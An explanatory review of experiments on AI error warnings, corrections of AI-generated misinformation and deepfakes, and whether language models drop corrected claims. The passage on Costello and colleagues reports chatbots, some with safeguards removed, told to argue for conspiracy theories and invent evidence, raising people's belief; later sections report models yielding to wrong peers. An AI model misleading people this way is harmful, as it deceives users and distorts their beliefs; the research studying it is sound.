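These experiments can't show whether people rely less on an AI that sounds unsure, because neither team varied how confidently the AI worded its answers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the tissue pictures to test a cruder way to express uncertainty, which is to tell people how often the system fails. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and a third group read nothing about accuracy. Two further experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows error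 rates on the pictures where the AI was always wrong.

| Experiment | What people read | AI on | AI switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
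| | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

People who were warned made fewer errors in every comparison, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In Experiment 1, error rates did not differ reliably between the two wordings. People told "20% wrong" made clearly fewer errors than people told nothing only in the second half of the AI phase, and the groups did not differ reliably after the AI was turned off.

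The general warning worked in Experiment 2 but made almost no difference in Experiment 3 while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, which *Warning people about the risk of AI error* interprets as a sign that the warning protected them. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the warning may have had a useful effect or very little effect.

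Unlike a correction or a label on a specific claim, a general warning also leaves people to work out which recommendations are wrong. In Experiment 1, the students who read nothing about accuracy made the most errors, even though they estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%.

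## Does correcting a false AI claim undo its effect on people?

A correction usually undoes only part of a false AI claim's effect. In experiments with an AI-written article and with deepfake videos, between a third and 60% of the effect remained after a message identified the article as misleading or the video as fake. A conversation with a second chatbot worked better, leaving people more doubtful about a conspiracy theory than they had been before a first chatbot argued for it, although some of the first chatbot's influence may have persisted.

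### An article by ChatGPT

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of countering an AI-written article, in two experiments with 1,223 US adults in total. In the first, most of the 603 participants read a 529-word article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a one-sided case and edited the result. Each copy named either ChatGPT or a person called Alex Kennedy as the author. A control group read about a retiring radio host instead. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "Reducing taxes for corporations and higher-income earners would ultimately benefit all of society."

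Some readers of the ChatGPT version also saw a message about AI. After the article, one group read the disclaimer that ChatGPT displayed at the time: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up biases from their training data and sometimes produce falsehoods. Psychologists call this kind of advance explanation inoculation. A third group first read a passage praising the accuracy of AI.

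The article influenced readers about equally under either byline, and none of the three messages detectably changed its influence. The prior warning made people trust AI-generated information less in general, but they still agreed with the article about as much as readers who saw no warning.

Spearing and colleagues added a debunking in their second experiment, with 620 people, because people who distrust ChatGPT may still be unable to see what is wrong with an argument about tax. They also used a new article, based on seven persuasive arguments that ChatGPT had produced on request, with fake experts and statistics. One argument cited a Professor Michael Roberts, who had supposedly shown that tax incentives for start-ups raise innovation by 30%. After the article, a 77-word debunking explained that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect,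 and that critics think the theory mostly benefits the wealthy and creates few jobs. One group received only the debunking, another received only a longer warning about AI before the article, and a third received both.

Spearing and colleagues do not give residual shares, but we can estimate them from the study's F statistics. An F statistic compares the gap between two groups with the variation within them. When the groups are about the same size, as they were here, the square root of F is proportional to the gap between their averages. F was 37.51 for the control group versus readers of the uncorrected article, and 12.05 for the control group versus readers who also saw the debunking. The residual share is therefore about √12.05/√37.51, or 57%. The table gives estimates for the other messages, calculated the same way.

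| Experiment | Message | Approximate residual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclaimer after the article | 90% |
| 1 | Prior warning about AI | 89% |
| 2 | Longer prior warning about AI | 70% |
| 2 | Debunking after the article | 57% |
| 2 | Prior warning and debunking | 24% |

Both reductions in the first experiment are small enough to be due to chance. In the second, the debunking clearly helped, with a standardised effect of 0.36, but the article had shifted opinions by about 0.85 on the same scale. Readers had some reason to keep believing part of what they had read, because the debunking did not say which of the seven arguments were false and acknowledged that the theory has supporters.

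Only debunking had a statistically significant effect by itself, but this doesn't show that it works better than prior warnings, because the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. If the two worked equally well, a gap this large would still arise by chance about four times in ten. A better reason to doubt prior warnings is that the shorter one in the first experiment had almost no effect.

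Readers who got both messages relied on the article less than readers who got either one alone, though the difference from debunking alone was barely significant. The article had no detectable influence on readers who got both, but the best estimate is that about a quarter of its influence remained, and the data are compatible with anything from none to about half. Spearing and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the combination as eliminating the article's influence.

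*Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with human sources and finds the same ranking. In it, 292 people read five invented news articles. In one article, a researcher says that the blood-pressure drug Cendexyl also treats menopause symptoms. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist then says that this is false, reveals that the drug's manufacturer had secretly funded the researcher, or does both. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliance on the false claim averaged 4.11 when it was left out and 6.87 when it went unchallenged. Reliance fell to 4.62 after the correction, 5.17 after the attack on the source and 4.17 after both, so 18%, 38% and 2% of the claim's effect remained.

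Attacking the source did far more here than warning people about AI did in the trickle-down experiments. The attack came after the claim and gave a reason why this researcher might be wrong about this drug, while the warning concerned AI in general. Ecker and colleagues also told readers in every version to disregard the original information, so even the group that read only the attack received a kind of retraction. The smaller remaining effects don't show that claims from AI are harder to discard than claims from humans, because the articles, questions and corrections all differed, and the ChatGPT byline made no detectable difference when the text was the same.

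### Videos labelled as fake

The European Union's AI Act requires people who make deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos generated with AI, to disclose that the videos are artificial. This assumes that viewers can ignore a video once they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested that assumption in three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people.

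The first two experiments used a deepfake in which John Carter, a fictional local official, appears to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confesses that someone saw her eating a burger. Some viewers first read a label saying the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video." Afterwards, viewers rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning impossible to say.

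Only the second experiment had all the groups needed for a residual share. Its control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Their average guilt rating was −0.29, compared with 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a label and 0.62 for people who saw the label first. The residual share is

(0.62 − (−0.29))/(2.14 − (−0.29)) = 0.91/2.43 ≈ 37%

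This figure is rough because only 34 people were in the labelled group. The range is about 10% to 65% after allowing for chance variation in the remaining effect. The first experiment had larger groups and found a bigger gap between labelled viewers (0.87) and the control group (−0.40), but it had no group that watched the deepfake without a label. If unlabelled viewers had given the same 2.14 as in the second experiment, 50% of the deepfake's effect would have remained despite the label.

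The remaining effect also appeared among people who believed the label. In the first experiment, the 52 people who were shown the label and agreed that the video was a deepfake gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the whole labelled group. More than half of these 52 said they thought Carter was guilty because of what he said in the video. In the second experiment, 45% of the people who had seen a warning and thought the video was fake gave the same reason.

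Some viewers in the second experiment saw only a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". This warning did not make them more likely to think the video was fake, yet their guilt ratings fell to 0.73, almost as low as with the specific label. The general warning also made people doubt a genuine recording of the same scene, in which an actor played Carter, and lowered guilt ratings for that video from 2.18 to 1.49. For this reason, Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings about deepfakes. Wrongly labelling the genuine recording as fake lowered the ratings even more, to 1.29.

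The 37% may overstate how much people rely on videos they know to be fake. John Carter does not exist, so participants were judging the guilt of a fictional man from a video that was fake even within the fiction. People who watch a crime film will say that a character is guilty, even though they know he is played by an actor. Some participants may have answered in the same way, about the man they saw in the video. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations but acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

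A larger follow-up makes this explanation less likely, though its case was also fictional. In Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, participants first read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash, so the video wasn't their only source for the crash they were asked about. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver, while a control group read only the briefing. In both experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK, a label stating that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was "likely to be false" made people less sure of the politician's guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than the control group did.

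The follow-up also tested whether labels work better when viewers have another reason to doubt the witness. The first experiment gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research suggested British listeners would find an Indian accent less credible. The British listeners in this experiment found it more credible, perhaps because flaws in a synthetic voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. People believed the socialite less, but the label had a smaller effect on her video than on the doctor's. Together, the label and the fraud convictions removed only about half the effect of the doctor's unlabelled video.

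Spearing and colleagues suggest that combining two messages worked much better for the article than for the crash because the article's debunking gave people reasons to doubt its conclusion, while nothing in the crash experiment suggested who else might have been driving. Without the politician, viewers were left with an unsolved crime, much as readers of the warehouse story were left with an unexplained fire. The attack on the witness was also an odd addition to the label, since her honesty is irrelevant if she never said the words.

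### A chatbot that misleads and another that corrects it

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used a conversation, which, unlike these two corrections, let people ask questions and defend the claim. In the first study, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a version of GPT-4o that lacked most of its safeguards. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to invent evidence.

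Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The people it had misled were then given a correction. First they read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a new instance of ordinary GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and instructions to identify and rebut each false claim.

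The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second study, 814 people talked to ordinary GPT-4o throughout. Their average belief rose by 11.9 points after the misleading conversation and ended 3.2 points below its starting level after the correction. One participant in that study was unsure whether the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That person's belief rose from 49 to 99 after the misleading conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

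After the correction, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. This doesn't show that the correction fully undid the false claim's effect, because a successful debunking adds new facts and should lower belief below its starting level anyway. A better comparison is with people who heard only the case against the theory.

| Group | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misled, before correction | +13.6 | +11.9 |
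| Misled, then corrected | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Heard only the case against | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The corrected group ended 6.3 points above the group that heard only the case against the theory in Study 1, and 9.7 points above it in Study 2. If the second group stands in for people who have the facts and were never misled, the residual shares are 6.3/25.7, or 25%, and 9.7/24.8, or 39%. Costello and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is an inference from their averages, and the gap may not be a residue.

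The main problem is that the two groups heard different arguments. The chatbot arguing against the theory had instructions to make the most compelling case it could, inventing evidence if necessary, and about 12% of its checkable claims in Study 1 were clearly false. The correcting chatbot had the narrower job of rebutting what the first one had got wrong. A less persuasive conversation would leave people believing the theory more, even if the original claim had no lasting effect. A fairer test would give misled people the full case against the theory and see whether they end up as doubtful as everyone else who hears it.

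Everyone also rated their belief immediately after the correction, so the studies don't show whether its effect lasts. In a fourth study, with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues gave the corrective conversation to both groups. It again reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, and it preserved the effect of the conversations that had argued against the theory. Of the newer models used in that study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and lowered belief by 14 points.

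Rebutting each false statement also has a limit, because a chatbot can mislead people with true ones. In Study 1, only about a quarter of the checkable claims in the misleading conversations were clearly false. Even the most accurate quarter of those conversations raised belief by 10.7 points. In a third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and it still raised belief by 4.6 points. A correction therefore has to address the conclusion and whatever the chatbot left out, as well as each false statement.

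### Why the results differ

The conversation probably worked best because it contained the most evidence against the false claim. The deepfake label gave viewers no information about the bribe or the crash, and the article's debunking offered a sentence or two of general criticism. The correcting chatbot could answer each point the first one had made and respond to the person's objections. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research by Costello's team that supports this explanation. Conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

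Yet the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation, since the bare label on the John Carter video left a smaller share of the effect (37%) than the debunking of the article did (57%). The video's effect may have been easier to undo. An argument about tax can be good whoever wrote it, so readers who learn that ChatGPT got some facts wrong may still reasonably like the rest. But a confession is worthless as evidence if the person never made it, which makes the 37% more surprising than the 57%.

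Costello and colleagues also used the measure most favourable to a correction. They asked people directly about the theory the chatbot had just discussed, and in the warehouse experiments direct questions missed most of the continued influence. Someone who rates their belief in a conspiracy theory at 10 out of 100 might still use it to explain a related news event, but no one asked the participants indirect questions to test for this after the correction.

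All of these experiments tested people within minutes, and the correction or label came just before or soon after the false claim. The pharmacy's letter, by contrast, reached the daughter a week after the chatbot's answer. Ecker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that a false claim's continued influence is stronger when the correction comes late, so real corrections of AI claims may well leave more of that influence in place than the corrections in these experiments did.

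### When the chatbot corrects its own mistake

A company could have its chatbot send the correction instead of writing a letter. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew repeated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how strongly they believed it, then chatted some more. Finally, either Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a web page corrected the myth. The table shows average results on seven-point scales.

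| Who corrected the myth | Change in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

The differences in belief change were small enough to be due to chance, but people thought significantly better of Drew when it had corrected itself. Several saw the correction as a sign of honesty, and others thought Drew was learning from its mistakes. In the other two groups, some people felt Drew had let them down, and one suspected its friendliness had been a cover for lying.

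Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repairs the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility, but their experiment doesn't quite show this because they didn't measure trust before the mistake. The chatbot may have lost some trust in all three groups, but less when it corrected itself. Every group also received a correction, so there is no way to calculate what share of the error's effect remained afterward. The finding that all three corrections worked equally well is also weak, because the reported tests appear to cover only 102 of the 120 people, and tests on groups this small could easily miss a modest difference.

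It is also unclear whether more trust is a good result. The researchers scripted both Drew's mistake and its correction, so a participant who concluded that Drew catches its own errors was wrong. Someone who draws that conclusion about a real chatbot may check its other answers less, including false ones it never corrects. The best argument for having the chatbot deliver the correction is that users are more likely to see it in the same conversation as the mistake than on a separate web page.

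People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew made the correction (correlation of 0.38), but not when the web page or Dr. Kerry did. Sen and Lee suggest building rapport so that later corrections work better. That seems premature after a single 15-minute chat, especially since rapport could also make people believe the chatbot's mistakes more readily.

### Does being corrected teach people to spot the next false claim?

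Correcting false claims one at a time would matter less if people learned from each correction how to recognise others. Rani and colleagues tested whether people learn this way in a month-long study of 67 participants. In sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed each item with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged it again. At the end of each session, they judged new items without help.

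The chatbot improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it, but the benefit didn't carry over to new items. On the unaided items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than at the start of the study, with nearly all of the decline on fake items. Accuracy before people used the chatbot in each session was 6.8 points lower by the fourth week, but that difference could be due to chance.

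Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may undermine people's own ability to detect misinformation. But the study had no group that did the same task without AI, so participants' accuracy may have fallen because they were tired or bored. They had usually recovered some of it by the next session, which fits fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot better than a lasting loss of skill. The firmer result is that a month of accurate, personalised corrections produced no sign of improvement. Yet about a quarter of participants started out sceptical and ended the month saying that the AI had taught them how to judge the news.

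People might learn more from a chatbot that asks guiding questions. When the chatbot did this, they tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better on the fake items they judged alone afterwards. This finding came from an exploratory search through 21 conversational strategies, and the correlation with later accuracy was only just significant, so the approach needs another experiment before it can be recommended.

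### What a good correction contains

The evidence most clearly favours naming the false claim and explaining why it is false. ChatGPT's disclaimer did neither and had no detectable effect. The debunking of the trickle-down article partly did both and removed a little under half of the article's influence, while the conversations that rebutted each claim brought belief below its starting level. If the false claim explained something, the correction should also offer another explanation if there is one. The warehouse experiments tested this directly, unlike the deepfake experiments.

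Adding a reason to doubt the source helps when the reason is relevant to the claim. In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, with 564 people, revealing a source's conflict of interest or record of false statements reduced the claim's effect to between 30% and 44% of its original size, even without a direct correction. A similar reason to doubt a chatbot might be that it had no access to the drug's label when it answered. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes is a poor substitute, and it can make people doubt accurate answers too.

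The source of a correction also matters, though probably less than its content. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026) reports that people endorsed misinformation less after a correction from a more accurate AI system, but the effect was small. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026), people accepted health corrections more readily from a government health authority than from a chatbot. They also slightly preferred corrections that presented the opposing argument before refuting it. Both differences were modest, and neither rules out using a chatbot for corrections, provided it has the facts right. This condition matters because GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories as against them.

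For the daughter, the most promising correction would be a full debunking in the same chat, with the pharmacist's name on it and a way to ask the pharmacist questions.

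## Does a language model drop a claim once it is corrected?

A language model often gives the new answer after a correction, but the old one can still influence what it writes. Models also make the opposite mistake, abandoning a correct answer because someone has withdrawn one of the reasons for it. Starting a new conversation with the right information probably works better than correcting the model partway through.

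Suppose the daughter returns to the pharmacy's chatbot and tells it that the two drugs do interact. A correction doesn't delete earlier text, so the context now contains her original question, the chatbot's false answer and her correction.

### Why the false statement stays

As a language model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token, computed from that token and the ones before it. To write the next token, the model uses attention, which gives each earlier token a weight based on how well it matches what the model is computing, then combines the stored information in proportion to those weights. A later correction can't change the numbers already stored for "no known interaction". It can only add new tokens, which may lead the model to give the old ones less weight. As *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out, standard attention draws on every stored token and has no mechanism for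 excluding selected ones. The weight on a withdrawn statement could still be too small to matter much, so it takes experiments to show how much influence remains.

### A corrected value keeps its pull

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, ran such an experiment with 200 short texts. In one, a meeting is on Thursday, and then a correction says it is on Monday. The text ends with "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the model's probabilities for the two days as the next word. Any mention of Thursday might make that word more likely, so a control version said instead that a dinner was on Thursday. The pull of the corrected statement is

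log(P(Thursday)/P(Monday)) after the correction − log(P(Thursday)/P(Monday)) in the control version

The pull is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A pull of x nats multiplies the odds of the old value by e^x, which is about 2.7 for one nat. In eight of the nine models, the pull was between 0.56 and 2.26 nats, so the odds of the old value were 1.75 to 9.6 times as high as in the control version.

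These ratios are not error rates. If a model would say Thursday 1% of the time in the control version, a pull of 0.56 nats raises that to 1.7%, and a pull of 2.26 nats raises it to 8.8%. Monday could still be the likelier answer in both versions, so this measure doesn't establish Ding's claim that the eight models still prefer a value after its correction. The figures also don't show what share of the statement's effect remains after a correction, because they don't include its effect without one.

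All nine were open models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Only two had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was the only model of the nine in which the correction made the old value less likely, cutting its odds to about a ninth. The other, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, still had a pull of 1.79 nats toward the old value, so assistant training doesn't reliably solve the problem.

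Ding then blocked attention between chosen parts of the text to find out how the old value reached the answer. As a check on the method, Ding first stopped the answer from attending to the correction, and the old value's pull grew in all nine models. In most of the models, stopping the answer from attending to the original statement left the pull intact. The pull nearly disappeared only when Ding stopped all the later text from attending to that statement. These models had carried the old value forward in the numbers they computed for later words, including the words of the correction. In three others, including the two largest, the answer drew on the original statement directly, and stopping it from doing so at least halved the pull.

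The paper's main experiment shows the same persistence in grammar. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer first seems to be what the man hunted, until "ran" rules that out. After reading this sentence, models were more likely to make the same kind of misreading in an unrelated one. Across 22 models, this effect was on average 76% as large as that of a sentence in which the man really does hunt the deer. Ding then replaced the stored numbers for "the deer" with those from a version of the sentence with a comma that prevents the misreading. This removed almost all of the effect in the 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter models.

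### Newer models and rejected changes

Ding's method requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, instead measured the accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A simulated user gave the details of 414 tasks over several messages. In one task, the model has to work out the price of four bags. In some versions, the user suggests buying two bags instead and then accepts or rejects the change. In another version, the user only clarifies a detail that the model already has.

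| What the user added | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.4% |
| A clarification that changed nothing | 51.0% |
| A change, then accepted | 49.9% |
| A change, then rejected | 47.4% |

A rejected change lowered accuracy by 8 points, but a harmless clarification lowered it by 4.4, so only about 3.6 points can be due to the rejected content itself. Chen and colleagues also found that the new errors often contained the rejected or outdated detail. They conclude that models tend to treat anything a user has mentioned as if it still applies.

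That conclusion fits some of the newer models better than others. In totals calculated from the paper's results for each type of task, a rejected change lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by about 9 points, 7 more than a clarification did. It lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash by only about 3 points each, less than a clarification did. Longer conversations clearly made these two models less accurate, but their totals show no extra drop for rejected content. The tasks also involved changes to a user's instructions rather than false claims about the world, though in both cases the model has to work out which of two statements still counts.

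### Dropping an answer that is still right

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested what happens when someone withdraws a reason for an answer and another reason still supports it. In their simplest task, a model chooses among three candidates. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. At first B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The right answer now depends on the scores:

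| Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Right answer now | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 5 | Still B | 46.7% |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | Changes to A | 93.1% |

All ten models answered essentially every question correctly before the withdrawal. A model that ignored the withdrawal would score 100% in the first row and 0% in the second. The averages are closer to the opposite pattern, which a model would produce if it treated the withdrawal as a reason to rule B out. In some of the written explanations, models did rule B out and compared only the other two candidates.

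Individual models varied widely around the average. Qwen3-14B kept the right answer 17% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91% of the time. All ten were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger models behind popular chatbots. Results also varied by task. In two sets of logic problems, the models again did worse when the answer should stay the same. But when they had to use reports of a person's movements to track where that person was, they did slightly worse when the answer should change (56%) than when it should stay the same (65%).

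Letting the models write a short explanation before answering raised their accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence helped less, raising accuracy by 8.6 points on the candidate task and by an average of only 3.2 points across all four types of task. Further training on examples of the candidate task raised these five models to about 99% on it, but added only 2 to 6 points on the other three. The models seem to have learned mostly how to do that task, and much less about how to reconsider evidence in general.

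The models Park and colleagues tested dropped too much after a correction, while those Ding tested dropped too little. The findings are compatible because Park and colleagues counted answers, and Ding measured shifts in probability that may not change the answer. Both results would make sense if models respond to a correction without working the problem out again, although neither experiment proves this.

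Dropping a claim that is still supported could be as dangerous as keeping a false one. For example, the chatbot might correctly advise halving the dose of Corvatine, citing a study and the drug's label. If a user then told it that the journal had retracted the study, the label would still support the advice, but a chatbot that behaved like Qwen3-14B might withdraw it. Anyone correcting a model should therefore say which conclusion is now correct, as well as which statement was wrong.

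### Models that take back their own answers

A model could notice that its claim is wrong and withdraw it unprompted. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often this happens. They asked three models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and kept only the wrong answers that the model itself contradicted when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born.

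Yang and Jia gave the model each question followed by its earlier answer and let it continue writing. The table shows how often it then admitted the mistake.

| Model | Questions with two conditions | Questions asking for a parent's famous child |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13% | 1.5% |

The models seldom retracted right answers. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 77% to 99% of the answers they retracted were wrong.

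To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier on unrelated questions to separate right from wrong answers using a model's internal numbers. When they applied it to these questions, it was poor at telling which answers were right but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. They therefore interpret the classifier's output as what the model "believes" at that moment, which may conflict with the answer the same model gives when asked separately.

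They then changed the signal directly. Pushing it towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including right ones, while pushing it towards "right" stopped nearly all retractions. This is good evidence that the models stood by their mistakes because the signal marked those answers as right, not because they detected the errors and failed to mention them.

These low rates come from small open models that answer straight away. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write long workings before they answer and often take back steps in them. The rates also don't measure whether a model would recognise the error if someone showed it the answer in a new context.

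### Is a model easier to mislead than to correct?

When a user does object, the model should change its answer only if the user is right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw answers from six simulated colleagues, and then answered again. In the comparison condition, three colleagues chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six chose the right answer or all six chose the same wrong one.

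The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that a revision makes wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that a revision corrects.

| Measure | Colleagues disagree | Colleagues agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, when all are wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% | 47.3 points |
| Recovery rate, when all are right | 32.7% | 51.5% | 18.8 points |

Qu et al. conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which would lower the recovery rate. The comparison condition exaggerates the asymmetry too, because the right answer already had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one, so the disagreeing colleagues were helping models towards the right answer. Without that comparison, the gap is much smaller, at 62.9% versus 51.5%.

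Qwen2.5-7B followed its colleagues almost regardless of whether they were wrong (96%) or right (98%), while Gemma-2-9B rarely followed them in either case (18% and 5%). Neither model was good at telling useful corrections from misleading ones. But the colleagues gave no reasons for their answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether models could do so if given evidence.

### Correct the conversation or start again?

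The best evidence on restarting a conversation comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which gave models instructions one piece at a time. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs, and later messages add that he makes 20 an hour and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and six types of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

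In another test, Laban and Hayashi ended the same conversation with a message repeating every detail. Comparing the results with those from a new conversation that lists the same details shows how much the earlier messages still hurt performance. The table gives average scores across four types of task.

| How the model got the details | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One message in a new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
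| Piece by piece | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Piece by piece, then all repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Repeating the details recovered only about half the loss. The other half, 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o mini, remained even though the last message contained everything the model needed. Laban and Hayashi found that models often tried to answer too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those first attempts.

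Both of these models are old, but the problem remains in newer ones. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models got 91.7% of tasks right when given all the details in a single message and 55.4% when the same details were spread over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which includes tests of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, also reports relative drops in accuracy of up to about 30% when users revise their requests partway through.

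A model's own earlier replies cause some of its later errors. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) gave models a video and revealed clues to a question about it one at a time. Deleting the earlier replies but keeping the user's messages raised accuracy in all six models they tested this way, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. When the researchers planted a wrong answer among the earlier replies, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 15.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, but only from 48.2% to 46.0% in GPT-4.1. Stronger models may therefore be much less affected by a wrong answer among their earlier replies.

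Deleting a model's old replies may not make its answers much worse in ordinary use. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that in real conversations, replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its answers about the same. A chatbot company could therefore remove a reply from the context once a user has shown it to be false.

None of these experiments compared restarting with correcting a false fact, so the case for restarting is partly an extrapolation. It is reasonable because a new conversation doesn't contain the false statement, unless the chatbot has saved it in its memory. The new message should probably not mention the mistake. When Chen and colleagues put a whole task in one message, accuracy was 91.7% if the message only stated the task and 84.2% if it also mentioned a change and rejected it.

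Restarting throws away useful information along with the error. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) measured the effect in a game of 20 Questions. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B chose the questions, and the researchers planted misreadings of some of the answers. Once the game had gone wrong, reaching the right guess took another 64 exchanges on average after starting over, compared with 10 using a method that estimated where the misreadings were, then checked or removed them. When misunderstandings arose naturally in a freer version of the game, the figures were 42 and 8. The difference was much smaller in conversations about finding a hotel and similar tasks, at 3.2 exchanges after restarting and 2.6 with the other method.

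Morosini and colleagues' restart kept only the fact that the guess was wrong, whereas a person starting a new chat can copy in whatever is still useful. The daughter can restate her question in one sentence, so she loses almost nothing by restarting. Someone who has spent three hours on a report with a chatbot would do better to edit or delete the reply that went wrong, if the program allows it.

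### How far this resembles people

In the waterworks experiment by Hey and colleagues, readers seemed to keep the original version of events alongside the correction, and a model's context also holds both the old claim and its correction. Ding cites a 2006 experiment that found a similar grammatical effect in people. Those who had just read a sentence like the one about the deer were slightly more likely to repeat the abandoned structure in a sentence of their own (33.6%, compared with 29.1% after a version with a comma).

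A person's memory of a correction can fade within a week, while a model has the exact wording for as long as it stays in the context. Yet models are bad at favouring the latest information. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that, in every one, old information disrupted recall of new information more than new information disrupted recall of old. This is the opposite of the usual result in people. The models gave more than 97% of their wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty.

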